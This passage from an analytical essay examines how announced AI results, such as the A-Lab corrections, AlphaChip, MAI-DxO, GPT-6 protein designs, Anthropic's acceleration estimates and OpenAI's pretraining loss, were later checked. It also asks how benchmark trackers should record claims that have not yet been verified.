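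Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, conceded in a LinkedIn post that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The formal correction took much longer. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the concerns about both identification and novelty. They re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers examined the new analysis. Briefly's summary of the notice, also titled *Author Correction*, reports that the re-analysis confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. The paper no longer counts those four. It now defines "novel" as new to the A-Lab's prediction software, not necessarily new to science, and its title says "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

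The A-Lab's 36 successes out of the original 58 targets give a rate of 62%, a modest reduction from 71%. The change in the meaning of "novel" matters more. Like GPT-5's ten solutions to Erdős problems, some of the A-Lab's products may have been new to the system but already known to scientists. The corrected claim still has value, because a laboratory that can work out a recipe for a compound missing from its data, and then make it, would save chemists a lot of time.

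The correction does not fully resolve the dispute. The 36 confirmed identifications are hard to reconcile with the critics' view that two-thirds of the products were disordered versions of known compounds, unless the two groups have different standards for what counts as making the predicted compound. The A-Lab team also did the re-analysis itself, but anyone with the X-ray patterns can check it by refitting them, without repeating the synthesis.

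### AlphaChip

Google's work on chip design gave outsiders much less to examine. A computer chip contains large blocks, such as memories, called macros. Engineers must decide where to put these before connecting them to millions of smaller parts, and the positions affect the length of the wires, and so the chip's speed and power use. Google treated the task like a board game in which a program places one macro at a time, receives a score based on estimated wire length and crowding, and learns from many games.

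In June 2021, Nature published a chip-layout method developed by Mirhoseini and her colleagues at Google. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers on all key measures. Google was already using the method to design its AI chips, called TPUs, and said that it saved thousands of hours of work on each new generation, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*.

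In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, the chip-design researcher Igor Markov argues that the Nature paper omitted critical steps of the method and most of the inputs needed to reproduce its results. Google released code in 2022, but parts were missing. A group at the University of California San Diego, led by Andrew Kahng, reverse-engineered those parts and tested the reconstructed method on public chip designs. In its tests, Google's method did not consistently beat human experts, commercial software or simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout and keeps mostly those that improve it.

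A 2022 study inside Google also found that properly implemented simulated annealing outperformed the Nature method, according to the San Diego group's *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, since revised). The Google study was not a repeat of the San Diego tests, because it used a different version of the code, different chip designs and different measures. Two different tests that agree are somewhat better evidence than one test run twice, though both could have made the same mistake in setting up Google's method.

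Google argues that this is what happened. *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) objects that the San Diego group skipped pre-training, used one-twentieth as many experience-collecting programs and half as many graphics processors, stopped training too early, and tested on outdated designs. The objection about pre-training is serious, because Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* explains that the method first trains on blocks from earlier chips and becomes better and faster as it solves more of them. A version without that training is therefore weaker than the one Google uses.

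Outsiders couldn't pre-train the system as Google did, because Google had trained it on its own chip designs. Google did not release a pre-trained model until 2024, and until then it could attribute any unfavourable result to the missing pre-training. When a method's advantage depends on private data, it is hard for outsiders to confirm or refute.

Nature's record of the dispute also changed in stages. In September 2023 the journal attached a notice to the paper saying that its performance claims had been questioned. Kahng, who had reviewed the paper and written a favourable commentary on it, retracted the commentary. In 2024 the research team published an addendum clarifying its methods and results, and released the pre-trained model under the name AlphaChip.

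Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Markov worked at Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, and Kahng had supervised Markov's doctorate. Google's evidence for AlphaChip is that it has used the system in three further generations of TPU, each time for a larger share of blocks and with a wider margin over its human experts. A company is unlikely to keep using a tool that makes its chips worse, so this is good evidence that AlphaChip is useful to Google. It is weaker evidence that learning from practice beats older and cheaper methods, because Google made the comparison itself, on designs that outsiders can't see, and mostly against people.

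A critic named Madden told Communications of the ACM that Google could settle whether AlphaChip produces "superhuman" layouts by running the public benchmarks itself. The test would be cheap for a company with Google's resources. Without it, the claim remains disputed more than five years after the Nature paper.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In June 2025, Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* introduced MAI-DxO, which has a language model play a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, question one another and decide what to ask next. Microsoft tested it on interactive versions of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. In each case, the system starts with a short description of the patient, asks questions, orders tests that each have an estimated price, and gives a diagnosis.

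Microsoft's MAI-DxO diagnosed 85% of the cases correctly, while 21 experienced American and British doctors got 19.9% right. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that the doctors were all generalists and that Microsoft had barred them from consulting search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI. Few doctors would work that way on a puzzling case. The rule handicapped the doctors far more than the system, because a language model can still draw on the text it was trained on.

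*Science* published the study, with a second comparison, in October 2026, 16 months after the announcement. In *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, the Korean journalist 박 (2026) gives the figures for doctors with and without references, and the results on a separate set of cases from American emergency departments.

| Test | MAI-DxO | Doctors | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, June 2025, doctors without references | 85% | 19.9% | 65 | 4.3 |
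| Journal cases, October 2026, doctors without references | 83% | 22% | 61 | 3.8 |
| Journal cases, October 2026, doctors with textbooks and web search | 83% | 36% | 47 | 2.3 |
| Emergency cases, October 2026 | 80% | 47% | 33 | 1.7 |

The system's own score moved by only two points, or about six of the 304 cases, which chance alone could explain. Access to references raised the doctors' score by 14 points, which cut the ratio of the system's score to theirs from almost four to a little over two. The ratio was lower still on the more ordinary emergency cases. Someone who had recorded "85%" in 2025 would have had almost nothing to correct, but would have had to halve the claim "four times better than doctors".

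News coverage of the Science paper used both versions. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. The subheading of 박's article said it was 3.7 times more accurate, the figure from the comparison with doctors who had no references, and applied this to emergencies as well as rare diseases, although the ratio on the emergency cases was 1.7.

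Even the fairer comparison has limits. 박 reports an objection from TechCrunch that in a real hospital, specialists or teams would handle cases this hard, not generalists working alone. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) makes clear that the study measured diagnoses in a simulation and did not establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft says the system reaches a diagnosis for a third to a half of the usual testing costs, but these costs are estimates from the same simulation. The company has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which could show whether the system improves their health and lowers testing costs.

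Microsoft published the new comparison in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The wording of its titles had changed from a path to medical superintelligence in the 2025 post to building it in 2026, although the measured advantage over doctors shrank between the two posts.

### GPT-6's protein designs

OpenAI tested its protein designs in the laboratory before announcing them. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code, and that laboratory tests had found evidence of binding across five targets. The task was to design minibinders, very small proteins that stick to a chosen spot on a larger one. Many medicines work by sticking to a protein.

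In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 studied the structure of each target and wrote code to design a shape that might fit it. A specialised model called SolubleMPNN then chose a sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, that should fold into that shape. Two other specialised models, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, predicted which candidates were worth making. OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested 322 of the designs. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 35 of them bound to their targets, a rate of 10.9%.

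The 10.9% is therefore the success rate of a pipeline that includes three specialised models. If the filters removed most of the bad shapes, a mediocre designer could still have reached a respectable rate. Measuring GPT-6.2's contribution would require putting shapes from another source through the same last three steps and comparing the results.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compared OpenAI's result, 35 binders from 322 designs (about 11%), with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model for designing protein shapes. The margin of error for 322 designs is about 3.4 points either way, too small to explain the difference. But the two studies used different sets of targets, and targets vary greatly in difficulty. In OpenAI's study, 18 of the 35 binders were for a single target, IL-17A, and only one was for another, TrkA. Five targets like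 IL-17A might have given a rate well above RFdiffusion's, and five like TrkA a rate below 2%.

In other experiments, GPT-6 wrote the amino-acid sequences itself. Given a known protein structure, it produced new sequences, of which 85% bound for one target and 62% for another. It also rewrote the binding parts of existing antibodies, and 128 of 182 sequences in one group and 179 of 272 in another still bound. These rates are higher partly because the model started from structures or antibodies already known to work. None of the laboratory experiments that Faisal and 凤凰网 describe had the model design both the shape and the sequence of a new binder without specialised models, so "intrinsic" describes each skill better than it describes the whole task.

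OpenAI's best computational result came from yet another model, its latest internal one. On MotifBench, a test of designing proteins around a required feature, 43.7% of that model's designs met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2, the model behind the minibinders, scored slightly below RFdiffusion. Combining the 43.7% with the laboratory results would credit one model with the results of different models, as happened with the versions of Llama 4.

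OpenAI also reports that its best internal model did worse than the specialised ESMFold2 at predicting a protein's complete structure from its sequence. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, OpenAI's model averaged 0.38 and ESMFold2 averaged 0.93. OpenAI warns that its models may have memorised some of the public structures in its computational tests. That concern does not apply in the same way to the laboratory results, because a newly designed minibinder has no published answer to memorise. However, the preprint gives no data on how tightly the proteins bind, whether they have any useful effect or whether they are toxic.

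Anthropic had published a similar experiment in August 2026, with a higher success rate. Its Claude models designed minibinders for 16 targets, and two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested them. Vonk (2026), in *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab*, reports that 354 of 1,320 designs bound, or 27%, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements. Claude chose and ran specialised design models that biologists already use. The 27% and 11% rates therefore measure different skills on different targets, and comparing them would be a poor way to rank the companies.

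### How long the checks took

| Announcement | First substantial check | Delay | What happened to the original claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, June 2021 | San Diego group's reproduction, autumn 2022 | More than a year | Notice in 2023, addendum in 2024 |
| GNoME, November 2023 | Cheetham and Seshadri's critique, April 2024 | About 5 months | Google DeepMind kept its numbers |
| A-Lab, November 2023 | Leeman and colleagues' preprint, January 2024 | 6 weeks | New title and lower count in the paper itself, 2026 |
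| MAI-DxO, June 2025 | Paper in Science, October 2026 | 16 months | New comparison in a new paper and post |
| GPT-6 proteins, November 2026 | Onava's tests, published with the announcement | None | Too recent to tell |

The two fastest outside checks required no new experiments. Chemists used their existing knowledge to assess GNoME's list of crystals and the A-Lab's X-ray patterns. The San Diego group took longer because it had to rebuild software that Google had only partly released. The speed of outside checks therefore depends heavily on what the developer publishes, even in fields where the final test is physical.

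OpenAI and Anthropic avoided the delay by having other companies test their designs before they announced anything. This is better than announcing a prediction, but the developer still chooses the targets and decides whether to publish, so a campaign that found no binders might never become public.

Leeman and colleagues had disputed the A-Lab's novelty claim by January 2024, but the correction did not appear until 2026. For about two years, readers of the Nature paper who did not know of the critique could have taken "novel" at face value.

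The A-Lab paper is the only one of the five whose headline claim has changed where it first appeared. A University of Minnesota page still lists the paper under its old title, and QxMD, a site that indexes research papers, still has the original abstract, with its claim of 41 novel compounds.

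## What happens to a tracker that admits unverified announcements, or refuses them?

A database that copied the A-Lab's 2023 claim of 41 novel compounds would have overstated the result for about two years, but waiting for the correction would have meant leaving out a robot laboratory that did make most of its targets. Benchmark trackers face the same choice every time a model launches, often with less time, because a newer model may arrive before anyone has finished checking the last one.

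### How one inflated score bends a frontier line

On a test scored from 0% to 100%, a five-point gain means more near the ends of the scale than in the middle. Analysts therefore often convert a score p to log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). On that scale, going from 10% to 25% is as large a step as going from 50% to 75%.

Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises by 0.5 on the log-odds scale every quarter, and Larch announces 25% for a model that an outsider would score at 10%. The exaggeration, in months of normal progress, is

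3 × [ln(0.25/0.75) − ln(0.10/0.90)] / 0.5 ≈ 3 × 1.10 / 0.5 ≈ 6.6

A tracker that records the 25% therefore dates the advance about 6.6 months too early. The table assumes that 10% was the true frontier on the day of the announcement and that one new leading model comes out each quarter.

| Months after the announcement | True best score | Best score on the tracker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 25% |
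| 3 | 15% | 25% |
| 6 | 23% | 25% |
| 9 | 33% | 33% |
| 12 | 45% | 45% |

After nine months the top score on the chart is correct again, even if nobody has removed Larch's entry. The slope stays wrong for longer. The next table shows a straight line fitted to the tracker's best score at the end of each quarter.

| Period used for the fit | True rise per quarter | Fitted rise per quarter |
|---|---|---|
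| The year up to the announcement | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| The year after it | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| The two years after it | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| One year before to two years after | 0.50 | 0.48 |

On the day of the announcement, progress seems to have sped up by 44%. Someone extending that line would expect the frontier to reach 50% in about six months, but it will take 13. A year later, the same entry makes progress look less than half as fast as it was. A fit to the whole three-year series is almost unaffected, so the error is largest when an analyst starts a new trend line at the suspicious point, as people looking for a break in the trend often do.

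The pace of progress on FrontierMath in 2025 depends on which starting score one uses. Epoch AI graded a survey of forecasts for the year against a starting score of 2.0%, with a note that the score was 24% after o3. Epoch AI's own test of the released o3 later gave 10%. The best score at the end of the year was 40.7%.

| Starting score | Rise in log-odds over 2025 | Average per quarter |
|---|---|---|
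| 2.0%, before o3 | 3.52 | 0.88 |
| 10%, Epoch AI's test of the released o3 | 1.82 | 0.46 |
| 24%, after OpenAI's announcement | 0.78 | 0.19 |

The fastest of these rates is more than four times the slowest. But the announcement did not obviously mislead the forecasters, since their median guess for the end of the year was 40%. They were predicting a level, which depends less on the starting point than a rate does.

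### Scores that feed into decisions

Correcting a chart with a better model doesn't undo decisions people made while the chart was wrong. South Korea's government has used Artificial Analysis' index in its contest to develop a national foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can build on. In the second round, Motif 3, from Motif Technologies, had the highest index score of any entrant, 47, but was eliminated in the overall assessment. According to 서 (2026), in *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?*, the result set off a dispute over "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model to raise its benchmark scores instead of its general ability.

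Artificial Analysis runs its own tests instead of accepting developers' numbers, but that did not prevent this dispute. If Motif had tuned its model to the tests, the judges were right to look beyond the index. Otherwise, the contest lost the entrant that did best on the one outside measurement. 서 gives no evidence that would settle whether Motif tuned its model.

The index drew more criticism in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 61, the same as its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and tied for fifth among 202 models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just said that artificial general intelligence had arrived. Many commentators concluded that the index did not reflect Astra's progress, and people in South Korea began asking whether the third round should use it differently. Choi Byung-ho, a professor at Korea University's AI research institute, warned against relying too heavily on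 benchmarks. Artificial Analysis replaced several of the index's tests a month later, so a contest that used the index in both rounds would be comparing scores from different sets of tests.

Forecasting questions depend on trackers too, because someone has to decide which published score counts as the answer. In Epoch AI's survey, the median forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, was 60%. Epoch AI first graded it against a best score of 66.3%, then changed that score to 72.6% after publishing its review. The change doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6.

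The wording of a question can also exclude a result. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people how the "best off-the-shelf AI system" would rank in a widely recognised programming contest by 2027. "Off-the-shelf" rules out a model that exists only inside a company, and "widely recognised" rules out a test the company made up. Nothing in the wording limits who can run the system, so a developer could enter its own model with a harness and computing budget that few customers would use. Carlini mentioned that OpenAI's o3 probably already ranked above 90% of participants, based on its recent results. Whether such a result counts would depend on whether the model on sale was the one that competed.

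### Models that strict trackers leave out

METR lists only time horizons it has measured itself, and its list has gaps. Its results page names three recent models without a time horizon: Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. METR says it has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI. Models it does measure may also appear late. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, and METR added it 77 days later, on February 3, 2026.

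Those 77 days are about 2.5 months. In Donahue's comparison, developers' scores are about five points too high on average. Near the middle of the scale, five points equal about 1.2 months of progress at the pace assumed for Larch. By this rough measure, an average announcement distorts a tracker's estimate of the current frontier less than waiting for a test like METR's does. But some errors, such as o3's, are much larger than average. If all other announcements were exact, waiting would be better only if at least 38% of announcements were as inflated as o3's.

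This comparison applies only to the present. A tracker that plots models by release date can make its history accurate later by filling any gaps, but an inflated entry stays in the history until someone corrects it.

Some gaps in a tracker come from rules about data. ARC Prize requires providers not to keep its hidden puzzles, and it paused testing of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over data retention. The pause protected the puzzles but left the tracker without a verified score for a leading model. ARC Prize has since published scores for a successor, Fable 5.2.

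When a tracker leaves out an unverified result, people often fill the gap with something less reliable than the announcement. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd asked whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos had broken the existing trend. Epoch AI had no official score for the model, so he used other people's estimates. Readers who wanted to know about the frontier then had to choose between Anthropic's figures and outsiders' guesses based partly on them.

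No outsider can supply verified results for a model that its developer keeps private. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model, which it called Model 2, that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers both models. A tracker limited to public models would have shown Mythos 5 as Anthropic's best while the company was already using a stronger one.

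Even an outside evaluator may have to rely on the developer's numbers. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests during ten business days of access. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. A tracker could correctly credit METR with the conclusion, but listing the result as independent would wrongly imply that METR also made most of the measurements.

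Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of METR's November update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. If that continues, strict trackers will have more gaps, mostly at the frontier.

### Anthropic's August risk report

Developers can also make their progress look slower than it is. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its products and that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company must observe or expect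 progress at double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and the increase must be plausibly due to AI, not to more computing power.

METR had access to a private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), that version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two".

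The public wording was true of the central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and that Anthropic thought it might already have passed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

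METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject. The report's evidence included a survey of how employees used the model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also cited its own earlier research, which found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys.

A company usually gains from a high score because it attracts customers and investors. Crossing a safety threshold, though, can bring obligations and scrutiny, so a developer may prefer a score just below the threshold. METR's published review does not show that Anthropic chose its wording for this reason. But a tracker that corrects developers' claims only downward would make this kind of understatement worse.

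#### METR's estimate

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR staff would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They based this on eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, equivalent to about two and a half people working full time, during which they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing.

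The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

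Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence it had seen, but readers can't check the figures that persuaded it. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

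The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a one-time jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. Adding the unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Only Anthropic could have supplied the unreleased models' scores, so a tracker that refused developers' numbers would have missed this evidence.

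Other choices bring the figure down. METR got 1.4 when it included all developers' models, and Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, the later slope is too steep, whereas Larch's inflated entry made the following year's slope too shallow. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with different sets of models and thought the data fitted a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

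The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. Epoch AI had found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of posts begun in 2024, nostalgebraist responded to METR's report by pointing out that the 2024 acceleration was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's trend did not steepen until late 2025, and then by a similar factor. On this view, both companies got one speed-up from training models to reason at large scale, and Anthropic got it later.

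That explanation fits METR's view that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause are among the redacted evidence, so outsiders can't weigh the two explanations. Whether an acceleration shows up also depends on the test. Epoch AI did not find the 2024 acceleration in an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows a model only five submissions and no outside tools.

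Forecasts are very sensitive to these differences. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see its redacted parts, reasons that progress comes from better algorithms and growth in computing power. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the pace of overall progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She assumes that researchers' work and the computing they use for experiments contribute equally to better algorithms, so researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that number. Allowing for uncertainty, she estimates that it has to speed up by a factor of four to nine.

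If the same steps start from METR's 1.4, algorithms need to improve only about 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, and researchers' work needs to go only about 2.6 to 3.2 times as fast. Cotra argues that the growing difficulty of finding new ideas also raises the required speed-up. A forecaster who starts from 1.9 and one who starts from 1.4 will therefore disagree widely about how much work AI is already doing, though both numbers come from the same report.

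Early in November, Anthropic told investors in its filing for a share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Developers measure how well it does this on text they kept out of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, records the probability it assigns to "chocolate", and does the same for every other token. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the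 average negative natural logarithm of these probabilities, so a lower loss means better predictions.

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), even though it would show competitors where OpenAI stood. The figures below are OpenAI's, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct next token.

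| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's latest internal model.

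The forecast depends heavily on the choice of trend. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months at the recent rate and 2.7 years at the old rate. It would take about a year at the average rate for the whole period, which is roughly 0.06 a year, based on the fall from 0.99 in late 2022 to 0.76 in 2026.

There is a good argument for preferring something closer to the average. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI was widely understood to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model behind the jump as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A company that solves an old problem and then applies a backlog of improvements will show a steep fall for a while. The steep line would then be weak evidence of the pace after the backlog runs out. gw offers this as the default explanation, not as an established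 fact.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, collects doubts about the measurements. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a newer model can have a higher loss per token without predicting the text any worse. If OpenAI did not correct for this, its record understates the progress at the time of the change and makes the later fall in loss look steeper. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubted this but considered it possible. OpenAI acknowledged that its test text was small.

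That text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so outsiders can't rerun the test. They can check whether loss behaves this way on other models, as Ivanov did in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* with 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The choice of text made little difference to the results, which counts against the objection that newer models do better on a test made of code because they train on more code.

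Ivanov's main finding is that about half of recent progress does not show up in loss. Among models with the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% of the 13.3-point annual rise at the frontier of downloadable models. The rest of the training process can therefore improve a model a great deal without changing its loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

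Pachocki wants AI companies to use loss in shared limits on development. In response, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published his company's loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. As Lorica summarises the objections, a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the wait to find better training methods.

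A limit on loss would also reward worse scores. Ivanov notes that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur, but may otherwise be arbitrarily capable. Companies could presumably find subtler ways to raise their loss. The main worry today is that developers exaggerate their results, but under a limit on loss it would be that they understate them.

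For now, only the developers can measure the loss of most leading models, so refusing their figures would leave no public data on pretraining at the frontier. METR's approach seems reasonable. It named the source, published the trend and discussed how to interpret it. Still, more people will probably see its chart, with a steep line beginning in February 2026, than read the explanation.

### Forecasters' errors

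Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that they were generally too low. They should have been too high if company announcements had mostly misled people about AI. Superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) and the general public underestimated progress the most. Superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

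One of Todd's own misses shows how much a forecast's measured error can depend on the version of the test. He predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. Epoch AI had repaired the benchmark in the meantime, and by its conversion 94% on the new version is equivalent to about 54% on the old one. If Todd had the old version in mind, his forecast was about 22 points too low rather than 62.

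The forecast errors in Todd's review are also correlated. If AI progress as a whole runs faster than expected, forecasts about mathematics, coding and revenue will all be too low, so eighteen months of unusually fast progress is closer to one observation than to dozens. Forecasters did better in Epoch AI's survey for 2025. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, but too low on OSWorld and 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test.

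Specialists made similar errors about Anthropic. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

Todd's result is a reason to take company leaders' expectations seriously, but a weaker reason to trust their companies' benchmark scores. A chief executive can be nearly right about where AI will be in a year while the company's launch post exaggerates what its model does today. A forecaster who had followed only verified results in 2025 and 2026 would have learned of each advance weeks or months late, missed the unreleased models entirely, and probably made the more common mistake of expecting too little progress.

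## How can a tracker record a claim before it has been checked?

A tracker can list a claim on the day it is announced, mark it as unchecked, and update the mark as evidence arrives. This can avoid much of the delay caused by waiting for outside tests and much of the need to retract announcements reported as facts. Arena's "preliminary" label works this way, but it has only two states.

### A record with four grades

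A fuller record would give each claim one of four grades.

| Grade | What has happened | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | The developer has published a score or result | Anything, including whether the developer obtained the number |
| Evidence published | The developer has released logs, code, data or a written proof | The evidence may be incomplete or cover only the successful attempts |
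| Rerun by others | A named outsider has repeated the test | Leaked questions or a faulty test would give the same wrong score again |
| Confirmed | A named outsider has used hidden questions, run a proof checker or repeated the laboratory work | People may read more into the result than it supports |

Each grade needs its own date, settings and checker. For a benchmark score, the settings include the model version, the harness, the reasoning effort and the set of questions. The record also needs a correction history that keeps the old values. For example, METR published the original and updated versions of its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report side by side, with an appendix listing the differences.

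Recording the date a result was announced separately from the date it was confirmed lets a tracker draw two frontier lines, one based on all announced results and one based only on confirmed ones. It also lets a forecaster rebuild the chart as it looked on any past day, as economists do with early GDP estimates that statistical agencies later revise. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a bad forecast came from poor judgement or from data that was later corrected.

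The next table shows the completed records for o3's FrontierMath score, which fell, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which held.

| Entry | o3 on FrontierMath | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | December 2024, by OpenAI: over 25% | November 20, 2026, by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude |
| Settings | Unreleased version, aggressive computing settings, 180 problems | Mathlib's existing formal statement |
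| Evidence published | A lower score from the same model, on the same day | 17 million lines of Lean code, on the same day |
| Rerun by others | April 18, 2025, by Epoch AI: about 10%, with the released version and 290 problems | November 20: dozens of people compiled the code |
| Confirmed | Never at 25%; the holdout problems were not ready | November 20: the checkers nanoda and con-leche accepted the proof. November 21: the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it |
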